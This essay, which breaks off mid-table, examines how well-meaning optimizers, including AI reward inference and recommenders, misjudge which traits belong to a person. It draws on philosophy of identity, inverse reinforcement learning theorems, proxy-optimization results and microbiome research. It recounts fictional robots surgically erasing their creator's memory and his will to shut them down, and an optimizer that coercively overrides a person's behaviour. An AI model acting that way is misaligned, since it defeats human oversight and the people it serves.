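# How Well-Meaning Optimizers Can Misjudge Which Parts of a Person Make Them Who They Are

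## What it means for something to be part of a person

An optimizer is any agent, human or machine, that picks actions to improve a measured outcome. A psychiatrist who adjusts a dose until a patient's depression score comes down is an optimizer, and so is a program that rewrites someone's letter to make it easier to read. Anyone who tries to improve a person this way has to decide which features to change and which to leave alone. Doctors, philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to decide, partly because they mean different things by "part of a person".

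Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands ..." is an early fictional example of the decision going wrong. Robots called humanoids spread from planet to planet, following a directive to serve people and keep them from harm. Sledge, the scientist who built them, tries to shut them down after seeing how miserable their care makes everyone. He falls ill, the humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up healthier and content, with no memory of his earlier life. In Writing Atlas's summary, the humanoids explain that a brain tumor had made him believe he was their creator and want to rebel. The operation succeeded by their objective, but it removed his knowledge of what he had made and his will to undo it, which Sledge would surely have counted as part of himself.

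### Needed, woven in, endorsed

People who call something part of a person may mean that the organism needs it to work, as it needs a liver. They may mean that it holds a psychology or a life story together, so that losing it would disrupt other parts. Or they may mean that the person endorses it, regarding it as their own and standing behind it. Even in quite ordinary cases, something can be part of a person in one of these senses but not another. One of the four cases below is an implant for deep brain stimulation (DBS), a treatment in which electrodes in the brain deliver an adjustable current.

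| | Does the organism need it? | Does it hold a psychology or life story together? | Does the person endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut microbes | Yes, many of them | Hardly ever | Most people never think about it |
| A memory of being bullied | No | Often, if it explains later choices | Often not; some would gladly lose it |
| A quick temper | No | Sometimes | Some defend it, others apologize for it |
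| A DBS implant | Yes, where it controls a disease | Sometimes | Varies; some come to experience it as self |

A feature is constitutive of someone if losing it would make them, in a stated sense, no longer themselves, rather than just worse off. Being biologically necessary isn't enough to make a feature constitutive. For example, a woman whose pancreas fails is seriously ill, but her friends would still recognize her as the same person.

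The middle column is hard to define. In *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues review the definitions of personality that researchers have proposed for DBS patients and find something missing in each. Synofzik and Schlaepfer count even low-level sensory and motor states as personality, so every brain intervention affects it to some degree. That definition is too broad to make useful distinctions, because a doctor who promised not to alter any part of a patient's personality could not even treat a tremor.

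Witt and colleagues offer a better account, which distinguishes a core from a periphery. Core attitudes have a "foundational function": when one changes, many others change with it. This at least suggests looking at how much else changes. But Witt and colleagues give no figure for how many attitudes have to change. Their own example is a person losing faith in God, which can rearrange a whole life and still be entirely that person's doing, so whether many other attitudes depend on an attitude is a separate question from whether it is the person's own.

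### Which person, and what the person is like

In her 1996 book *The Constitution of Selves*, the philosopher Marya Schechtman separates two questions about identity. The reidentification question is whether, for example, a patient who leaves the hospital is numerically the same individual who went in. The characterization question is which actions, beliefs and traits belong to that individual and make her who she is.

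Much of ethics seems to depend on reidentification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) starts from the idea that a person can be responsible for a past action only if he is the same person who performed it. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman holds that blame, compensation and similar concerns depend on characterization instead.

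Whoever is right about blame, a helper needs the characterization question, because nearly every intervention that a patient survives leaves them numerically the same individual. (Sledge is a hard case only for philosophers who tie numerical identity to memory.) *Losing Meaning* (Leuenberger, 2021) retells the story of Sam, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. Sam took Prozac for depression and lost his rough edges, along with an interest in pornographic videos. He felt this as a loss. The style he had defended for years "now seemed not a part of him but an illness", in Kramer's words. Sam was still numerically the same man, but the drug had changed what he was like and what he could claim as his own.

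Schechtman answers the characterization question with narrative identity, the account of their life by which a person makes sense of who they are. In the 1996 version, a trait or experience is someone's own because, and to the degree that, it figures in her self-narrative. The book chapter *Narrative Self-Constitution*, which sets out this family of views, stresses that a person selects and interprets what goes into the narrative, claiming some things and excluding others, rather than recording everything that happened. Schechtman compares this to cooking, where an ingredient takes on flavor from the rest of the dish. The same stubbornness may be central to one woman's account of herself and minor in her sister's. If this is right, no one can draw up a general list of constitutive traits and apply it to each patient.

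A self-narrative also needs listeners. Other people supply much of its material, and they can refuse to believe it, as happens to patients with invisible chronic illnesses. *Narrative Self-Constitution* treats that refusal as a harm in itself, because it is hard to go on living as someone nobody else recognizes. Sledge is an extreme case. The humanoids, which by then run almost everything around him, attribute his account of himself to a tumor. Underhill, a salesman who had heard that account from Sledge and helped him resist the humanoids, visits him in the hospital and then gives up.

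An obvious objection to narrative accounts is that people can easily tell different stories about themselves. Schechtman imposes two constraints: the person must be able to articulate how her life hangs together, and her story must cohere with basic observable facts. De Haan and colleagues think these constraints are far too loose. A deep brain stimulation (DBS) patient who turns reckless can say "this is a side effect" or "this is who I actually am", and both stories fit the facts. They add that sometimes the right response to such a change is to adjust the stimulator, and a theory based only on stories cannot explain why. This objection seems fair, at least against anyone who would use narrative as the sole test.

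Other objections do less damage. Galen Strawson has argued that some people, whom he calls Episodic, don't experience their lives as a continuing story at all. Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera (2010) reply that Elyn Saks's reflections on her schizophrenia, in her autobiography, cast doubt on whether Strawson's Episodic self is coherent. But one memoir of painful fragmentation can't settle whether contented Episodic people exist. Schechtman has since narrowed her claim. The interviewer in niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative* describes her 2014 position as saying that a person's identity unfolds through time, rather like a piece of music, and requires no skill at narration. She still thinks self-narratives help with practical questions about selfhood, which is the part of her view a doctor would want.

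In 1996 Schechtman suggested that a trait is not part of a person's identity if she doesn't acknowledge it. Mackenzie and Poltera allow that such a trait can be part of her identity, even if she has no autonomy with respect to it. Their view is safer for a helper to adopt, because people leave a lot out of their stories about themselves, including things they would badly miss.

### Authenticity: found, made or identified with

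A trait or choice is authentic when it is a person's own, and theories differ on what makes it so. *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies* uses the philosopher Alexandre Erler's division of these theories into three accounts: a true-self account, an existentialist account, and Harry Frankfurt's. To see how they differ, suppose a man has a quick temper, and his doctor offers him a pill that would calm him down.

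An essentialist thinks that being authentic requires discovering your true self. The idea goes back to Rousseau. *Ideal personhood through the ages* recounts that he believed society corrupts a naturally good inner self and recommended introspection as a way back to it. On this view, the man with the temper has to find out whether it belongs to his core. If it does, the pill will make him less himself, but if a rough childhood covered up a gentler nature, the pill will restore that nature.

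Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, doubts that anyone has a core of this kind, fixed deep down and untouched by outside influence. Evidence about how people judge a "true self" gives even more reason for doubt. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* cites a review by George Newman and colleagues, who found that people tend to emphasize the good features of a true self, especially the moral ones, whether it is their own or someone else's. Nina Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self depends on the observer's values, and that no behavior could count against it, since even consistently deplorable people are judged to be good deep down. So a doctor who dislikes shouting will be inclined to conclude, in good faith, that a patient who shouts is really a gentle man.

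Existentialists deny that there is a true self to discover. They think a person is authentic when he faces up to his options and shapes his own character, within the limits his genes and society set. *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'?* considers an offender who volunteers for a brain intervention that will help him feel remorse, and notes that an existentialist can count this as self-creation. The man with the temper may likewise take the pill or refuse it, but he may not justify continuing to shout at people by saying he was born that way. Critics usually object that people can only choose on the basis of values they already have. A helper also faces a more practical problem, because the theory offers no guidance about the man's temper until he has chosen.

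Frankfurt looks at how a person's desires relate to one another. According to Pomona College course notes on his 1971 paper, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves him to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Merely wanting to have a desire isn't enough. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug to understand it, but has no wish to act on it. He then describes three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act, so he can sensibly claim that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. The wanton has no view about which of his desires should move him to act.

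On Frankfurt's account, if the man shouts but wishes the urge had not made him do it, the temper is something that happens to him, and the pill removes something that is not part of him. If he is glad to be someone who shouts at bullies, the temper is his. If he has never thought about it, the account does not settle whether it is his, and many people must have many traits they have never thought about.

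Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should count as the person's own any more than a first-order one, given that the person might have a third-order desire to be rid of it, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment ends this regress. Watson called this arbitrary, and Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later conceded that the notion was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt replaced it with wholeheartedness, which roughly means being undivided about what one wants to be moved by. Peeters thinks the later versions of Frankfurt's account stop the regress but still fail to explain what makes someone a person.

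The Pomona notes raise a different problem, more serious for anyone considering interventions, about whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with one another. After surgery, Sledge is content and undivided, so an examiner who checked only whether he now endorses his desires would find nothing wrong. Leuenberger avoids this problem by judging the process of change. If a hypnotist makes someone dislike apples, even that trivial dislike is inauthentic because of how it was produced. This explains what is wrong with Sledge's contentment. But since a process view treats all aspects of the self alike, it can't tell a conscientious doctor with a willing patient and plenty of time which traits to be careful with.

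### Two ways to be wrong

An optimizer's objective is the quantity it tries to raise, such as hours slept or happiness reported. The optimizer also needs a model of the person, and any model treats some of what it records as noise, meaning variation in the person's behavior or makeup that, in that model, carries no information about what they value. What counts as noise depends on the model, so a fluctuation that a sleep clinic ignores might be what a novelist values most about her nights.

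People also apply the label to themselves, often sensibly. Leuenberger's example is a woman who knows she gets "hangry" (irritable when hungry), so she stops searching for reasons behind her anger and has lunch. The biochemical explanation keeps her story coherent but removes the episode's personal meaning, and she is glad of it. Sam got the same kind of explanation, probably rather suddenly, for a trait he cared about, and it made him doubt that the trait had ever been genuine. Likewise, once the tumor in Williamson's story is on the chart, nobody has to answer Sledge's reasons for rebelling.

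Wrongful removal is the error of changing or deleting something that is part of the person. Sam is a plausible but imperfect example, because he too came to see his old style as illness. Wrongful retention is the error of protecting an affliction because someone mistook it for part of the person. The case of Tess, another of Kramer's patients, shows how a doctor might make this error. According to *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, she had been abused as a child, was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, and several treatments had failed. On Prozac, her work and relationships improved. She stopped taking it after nine months and stayed well for about eight more, then told Kramer she was slipping. "I'm not myself," she said. A doctor who had only met Tess while she was depressed, and who did not treat her melancholy because it seemed to be her nature, would have left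 her ill and, by her own account, less herself.

The article doesn't treat Tess's word as final. According to the article, it is natural to believe her because she is the one reporting, but it is also odd to call a state authentic when a drug produces it. Sam and Tess are only two patients, described by the psychiatrist who treated them. Their cases make both errors plausible but don't show which is more common.

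With a fixed amount of information, a helper can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose she puts probability *p* on a trait being constitutive and 1 − *p* on its being only an affliction. Call the harm of wrongful removal *R* and the harm of wrongful retention *K*. Changing the trait has an expected harm of *pR*, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*K*, so she should change it only if *p* is below *K*/(*R* + *K*). If wrongful removal is nine times as bad as wrongful retention, she should act only when *p* is under 0.1. With that threshold, she will wrongly change fewer people like Sam but leave more people like Tess with their afflictions. To do better by both, she has to learn more about the person or find a change she can undo, which lowers *R*. For example, clinicians can turn a stimulator down, whereas nobody in Williamson's story can restore Sledge's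 memories.

The sum oversimplifies the problem. It does not allow for a trait that is both an affliction and part of someone, the subject of the dispute over authenticity in anorexia. It also works only if *R* and *K* sit on one scale of better and worse, and de Haan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they do. They point out that a DBS patient may judge a change in personality unwanted and still say that it is more who they really are. A clinic that scored its results by patient satisfaction would count that change as a failure.

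## Separating what a person values from noise in their behaviour

Reward inference means estimating what someone values from what they do, say or choose. A nurse does it when she concludes that a patient who always leaves the peas dislikes them, and a film service does it with viewing records. When the evidence is actions, computer scientists usually call the method inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for actions that earn it.

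People misjudge, forget and give in to temptation, so a method that assumed people want everything they do would mistake these slips for preferences. Most methods therefore treat some behaviour as noise. What they count as noise affects which parts of a person's life an optimizer will protect and which it will remove.

### The noisy-choice model

The standard model makes better options more likely without making them certain:

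*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*βR*(*a*))

Here *a* is one of the options open to the person, *P*(*a*) is the probability that she picks it, and *R*(*a*) is its reward, a number for how much she values it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's probability is its exp(*βR*) divided by the sum of exp(*βR*) over all the options, where exp is the exponential function. The number *β*, which is zero or larger, measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. At *β* = 0 she picks at random, and as *β* grows she picks the best option almost every time. In between, she makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely, which is a sensible first guess about most people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for tasks with several steps, where *R*(*a*) becomes the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a*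 now and acts well afterward.

Suppose a woman stays home on 70% of evenings (option A) and sings with a choir on the other 30% (option B). Dividing one probability by the other gives 0.7/0.3 = exp(*β*[*R*(A) − *R*(B)]). Taking logarithms,

*R*(A) − *R*(B) = ln(7/3)/*β* ≈ 0.85/*β*

The record doesn't determine *β* and the gap separately. The gap is 0.85 if *β* is 1 and 0.085 if *β* is 10. But for any positive *β*, staying home has the higher inferred reward, and the choir nights count as errors. An assistant that plans her evenings to maximize this reward will keep her home every night. It estimates that each choir night lowers her reward by 0.85/*β*, so canceling them all would raise it by about 0.25/*β* per evening on average.

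A woman who values the mixture itself would leave the same record. Suppose her ideal is to spend 70% of her evenings at home, and her satisfaction drops with the square of the distance from that share. She is already at her ideal. The assistant's plan puts her at 100%, which is as bad for her as 40%.

Or she might love the choir above everything and stay home mainly to rest her voice. Then staying home, which she does more often, is a means to singing, and the fitted model has the two backward. Even a small mistake of this kind can do a lot of damage, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In its main example, an agent's objective gives a little reward for a step on the way to a goal. The agent then scores best by stopping at that step forever, because going on to the goal commits it to a long stretch that earns very little. It's also possible that the singer goes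 to choir whenever she isn't tired, in which case she picks the better option every night and makes no errors.

The order of the evenings would help a little. If choir nights never fell back to back, independent slips would be an unlikely explanation. But the basic model ignores the order because it treats each evening as a separate draw. Even a model that used the order would find no pattern if the woman likes variety and decides on a whim.

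Recommender systems run into the same problem. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, gives the hypothetical example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. With no other information, the most accurate strategy is to predict romance every time, which is right 70% of the time. Predicting each genre in proportion to the user's viewing is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Adding data about individual films may not change which genre gets recommended. Using a public data set of film ratings, Steck estimated that people who want a given genre are about 2.1 times as likely to play its top film as its tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to want romance as action, and so is more likely to play the tenth romance than the top action film. The most accurate list of ten therefore has no action films.

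Steck's remedy, calibration, reorders the list so that its mix of genres is close to the user's past mix, which makes the recommendations somewhat less accurate. For their survey *Calibrated Recommendations*, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) found 53 papers on the idea. They warn that old preferences may no longer apply, and that calibration can narrow the list for someone whose past viewing was all of one kind. A more basic problem, for a helper that does more than recommend films, is that calibration preserves whatever was in the record. If a man spends 30% of his evenings drinking alone, a calibrated helper would keep giving him those evenings, which is wrongful retention. Steck also mentions that several people may share an account, so the 30% might reflect someone else's taste.

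Fitting a single reward to data from many people can erase some of their points of view. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticizes an earlier method that pooled survey answers about which patients should get a kidney and fitted one set of scores to them. An algorithm using those scores always chooses the higher-scoring of two types of patient, although respondents sometimes chose the other. Some of those choices may have been slips, but others presumably came from people who disagreed.

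### Why behavior alone can't settle it

A better model of choice is not enough to separate a person's values from noise in their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no model can recover those values without assumptions that the behaviour can't supply.

They begin by splitting a person into two parts. The reward function *R* is what she wants. The planner *p* is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her skill, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy *π*, which is what she does in every possible situation:

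*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer sees behavior and has to infer *R* from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further observation could add nothing.

It still doesn't work, because for any reward function at all there is a planner that produces exactly her behavior. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs *π* whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, which fit perfectly and are plainly absurd:

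- Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her behavior regardless. She doesn't care whether she sings or stays home.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational, and every slip was exactly what she wanted.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. She dislikes everything she does and reliably does it anyway.

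A fourth pair, which is more alarming, reverses both halves of whatever explanation seems sensible. A woman who loves singing and is fairly good at arranging her life around what she loves will behave exactly like one who hates singing and is equally good at arranging her life around what she hates. An optimizer that adopted the reversed reward for the first woman would consistently work against her. Acting cautiously wouldn't guarantee safety either. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the optimizer does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst loss any course of action could cause.

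When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces *π*, and this step takes very little code, so no such pair can be much shorter than *π* itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs is a program for *π* plus a few extra lines, which puts it close to that minimum. The reversed pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about the same length. These results hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

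The remaining step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify exactly how large the person's biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include how much more, and why. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle involving gambles, they differed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. These examples make the conjecture plausible, but proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would nearly solve the original problem.

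Separating values from noise requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, that no observation could supply. They compare their result to David Hume's point that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. The noisy-choice model makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what they value more over what they value less. People must share many others, since the theorem also applies to them when they guess at each other's motives, and they still often agree.

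The theorem applies to a choice between two reasonable explanations as well as to explanations no doctor would believe, such as that patients want the opposite of everything they do. Take Sam, the patient who lost his rough edges on Prozac. If his old habits belong in the reward, the drug took away things he valued. If they belong in the planner, as distortions that depression introduced, the drug freed him to act on what he had valued all along. Both explanations fit everything he did before treatment, and Sam seems to have moved from one to the other.

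Asking him is often a good next step, but his answers are behavior too. Taking them as sincere and well informed is another normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Evidence about how someone reaches a decision might help more. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimated her chances from the cards and called because she expected to win, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, and called for that reason, she wants Bob. To apply this to a real Alice, someone would first have to solve the hard problem of finding out which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents her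 chance of winning.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an optimizer that can change a person's behavior directly, by methods such as propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery. If the person is less than perfectly rational, an optimizer confident of their reward function gains by overriding it, if only to turn them into a perfect maximizer of that function. The woman in the choir would become someone who never chose to go. Under their definition, even leaving her as she is counts as overriding her reward, because the mathematics has no neutral starting point. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". In these terms, the humanoids' operation on Sledge would look like a clear success if they were right about what he valued.

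### Learning a person's errors from data

If an observer has to assume something about a person's errors, perhaps it can learn most of the details from data. Shah and colleagues tried this. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will conclude that she wanted to finish on time. One who thinks she overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant with that theory might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

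In the experiment, simulated people moved around a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly. Others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Every type also had a noisy version that made choices according to the model above. A neural network learned how the simulated people planned and used this to infer the rewards.

To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Each of their two methods also added an assumption of its own. One method was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks and learned the planner from those. The other was given no rewards, but its network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner, which built in the assumption that people are nearly rational. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that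 each method could earn by acting on what it had inferred.

| Simulated person | Assumes perfect planning | Assumes noisy choice | Learns planner from known rewards | Learns planner from a near-rational start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Noisy chooser with no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Average of all twelve types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

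The 8.5 came from a program that allowed for no noise. It treated every random step as deliberate, so the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. Assuming noise where there was none did much less harm. Both learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption, so learning what errors a person makes can help.

But the second method depended heavily on its near-rational start. Without it, the average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, about what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The networks were also imprecise. When the observed planner was perfect, an exact calculation in place of the network reached 98.1%, and Shah and colleagues judged that the networks' loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Better networks would reduce this loss but would still need the assumptions.

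The experiment involved no real people, and Shah and colleagues point out that real people probably have different biases in different parts of life. Also, no clinic knows what a patient truly wanted in seven-eighths of her past decisions. More importantly for the choir example, rewards in the experiment belonged to individual squares, so none of the simulated people could value a mixture.

### What an objective leaves out

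An optimizer can be right about everything in its objective and still do harm through what the objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with *L* attributes, each of which a person would like more of. Resources are limited, so a function that increases with every attribute has to stay under a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimizer's objective includes only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

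Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were above that, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resources on something in the objective and score higher, so that state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender and four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective because they are easier to measure. Those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the system started with plenty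 of diversity and well-being, total value may rise at first, but it ends lower than it began.

The theorem relies on competition for resources. For example, a novelist might do her best writing at three in the morning, while a sleep clinic treats her with the sole objective of increasing her hours of sleep. The treatment could end her writing even if nobody at the clinic dislikes it or knows about it, because writing and sleeping use the same hours. Her accent isn't part of the objective either, but it takes no time away from sleep, so the clinic has no reason to change it. A helper can therefore narrow down what it is likely to harm by asking what else uses the same time, money or attention as the thing it is trying to increase.

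Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which reaching the floor is a disaster. The first, loosely, is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set.) This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the first condition holds, then for any outcome, however bad, there is a floor low enough that the optimizer will eventually produce something at least that bad.

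Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty count equally, but an optimizer tries to increase only happiness. If the world starts with 2 units of each, the optimizer finishes with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than before. If the world starts with 3 units of each, the same result is a clear loss. The condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't by itself guarantee harm. It also excludes any situation where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimization can reduce the omitted goods there too.

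Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. This is easier to apply to an actual patient. The clinic could ask the novelist whether any amount of sleep would be worth giving up writing at night completely. If she says no, the objective needs to include the writing. Someone who lies awake at three worrying about money would presumably be glad to stop. But somebody has to think of the question, and omitted features are often the ones nobody thought of. Neth's results are also about the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm would appear.

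Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The optimizer can hold constant every attribute the objective omits, or the person can keep revising the objective as things change. Their guarantee for revision assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Neth replies that the problem arose because some things are hard to measure, and both remedies require measuring them. A more modest option is for the optimizer to stop whenever the person's life seems to be getting worse, but this still depends on somebody noticing.

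### Changed values or tired answers

In the cases so far, the person's values stayed the same while someone tried to infer them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people's moral choices are. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

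Each session had 60 of these comparisons and took about 22 minutes. People could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results come from these 404, who may well have more patience than most people.

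People changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when the pair involved more tradeoffs, when their choices drew on more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller earlier study, had linked instability to response time and to how difficult people found the comparison.

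Keswani and colleagues take these links as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise. The link with difficulty is weaker evidence than it looks. They measured difficulty with a form of the noisy-choice model in which a patient's reward is a weighted sum of the eight features:

ln[*P*(A)/*P*(B)] = Σ *β*<sub>F</sub>(*A*<sub>F</sub> − *B*<sub>F</sub>)

*A*<sub>F</sub> and *B*<sub>F</sub> are the two patients' values on feature F, *β*<sub>F</sub> is the weight the person gives that feature, and Σ sums over all eight features. When two patients score almost equally, the model predicts a choice close to a coin toss. Someone whose values stayed the same would therefore also change her answer most often on the hardest pairs.

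Better evidence comes from fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues then sorted people by how steady their answers and fitted models were, and found three patterns, most of which have at least two plausible explanations.

| People | What their choices showed | If it reflects what they value | If it doesn't |
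|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answers (196) | They relied more and more on their most important feature | They had worked out what mattered to them | They were tired and took a shortcut |
| Unsteady answers, steady model (55) | They used many features, with nearly constant weights | They preferred to think through each hard case | They had not yet formed a preference |
| Unsteady answers, unsteady model (153) | They used many features and changed the weights a lot | They judged each case separately | They answered quickly and partly at random |

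The first row could describe either of two women. One might decide by the third session that years of life gained matter more than anything else. The other might by then be too bored to read eight lines about each patient, and look only at years of life gained. They make the same choices, but an optimizer should follow the first woman's later answers and probably go back to the second woman's earlier ones, from when she was still reading everything. (Even when someone's values really change, which version should count is a further question.) The study recorded what people chose but not why their choices changed, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of learning from choices.

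A model can predict someone's choices accurately without capturing their values. Keswani and colleagues trained a program on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. One such program's error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people with unsteady answers and models than for people who were steady in both. But the steady people were also increasingly basing their choices on a single feature. If some of them did so because they were tired, fatigue made them easier to predict. An optimizer that trusted its model whenever the predictions were accurate would then be most confident about people whose choices partly reflected fatigue rather than their values.

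Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons such as "I stopped reading the rest" should help identify noise, but their own data suggest some caution. They asked people who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. On this measure, the people with the steadiest answers gave the least accurate accounts, probably because they named more features than their choices reflected. The difference was borderline, and two other measures of self-knowledge showed no clear difference between the groups. The extra features might be values that tired people had stopped acting on, or just what people think a fair person should consider.

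## Finding out what a component does before removing it: the microbiome and other parts once thought useless

A helper who wonders why a woman goes to choir can at least ask her. But she doesn't know what the bacteria in her colon do, and her choices don't reflect it either, so somebody has to find out what happens when parts like these are missing.

Doctors have often removed seemingly useless parts of a person without first finding out what they do. Rees, Bosch and Douglas (2018), in *How the microbiome challenges our concept of self*, recall that biologists long treated the microbes living in people as either harmful or insignificant. Surgeons were taught that the adult thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, no longer did anything useful. Both beliefs now look mistaken, although the evidence about the thymus is weaker.

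### What gut microbes do, and how antibiotics remove them

The microbes that live in and on a person make up her microbiome. They account for about half the cells in her body, and the largest community is in the gut. Some gut bacteria ferment fiber into butyrate, which the cells lining the colon use as fuel. In *Antibiotic-Driven Gut Microbiome Dysbiosis*, Niculescu, Iacob and colleagues (2026) credit these bacteria with helping to keep the gut lining intact and restrain inflammation. Others alter the bile acids that the liver makes, which helps protect against *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often causes infections after antibiotic treatment.

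An antibiotic attacks something that bacteria have and human cells lack. Many harmless gut bacteria have it too, so they die along with the bacteria the doctor wants to kill. In the sleep clinic example, the novelist's writing was at risk because it used the same hours as sleep. A helper should check for that kind of competition, and also for anything that could be harmed because it resembles the target.

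It is hard to tell from a list of species which losses matter. Niculescu and colleagues explain that different species can often do the same job, so a gut may lose one and work as before. But some rare species have a large effect on the whole community. A doctor who dismissed the rare ones would make the same mistake as the assistant that canceled the choir nights because there were fewer of them. Niculescu and colleagues also warn that many reported links between a disrupted microbiome and disease are only associations.

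### A probiotic that slowed recovery

Many people take probiotics (live microbes meant to improve health) after antibiotics, on the plausible theory that good bacteria should replace the ones they lost. *Post-Antibiotic Gut Mucosal Microbiome Reconstitution Is Impaired by Probiotics* (Suez, Zmora and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this theory in mice and people. In the human part, 21 healthy adults took two common antibiotics, ciprofloxacin and metronidazole, for a week. Eight of them then took a commercial probiotic with 11 strains for 28 days, six got back their own gut microbes from stool they had given before the antibiotics, and seven got no treatment. The researchers collected stool and also sampled the gut directly by colonoscopy.

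In *Probiotics impact the antibiotic resistance gene reservoir along the human GI tract*, Montassier, Valdés-Mas and colleagues (2021) later used the same samples from these 21 people to count resistance genes, which let bacteria survive antibiotics. The table combines both sets of results.

| After the antibiotics | People | Return of their own microbes | Types of resistance gene in the gut after 21 days |
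|---|---|---|---|
| Probiotic | 8 | Slowest, and persistently incomplete | Increased further in the gut lining |
| Their own stored microbes | 6 | Nearly complete within days | Decreased |
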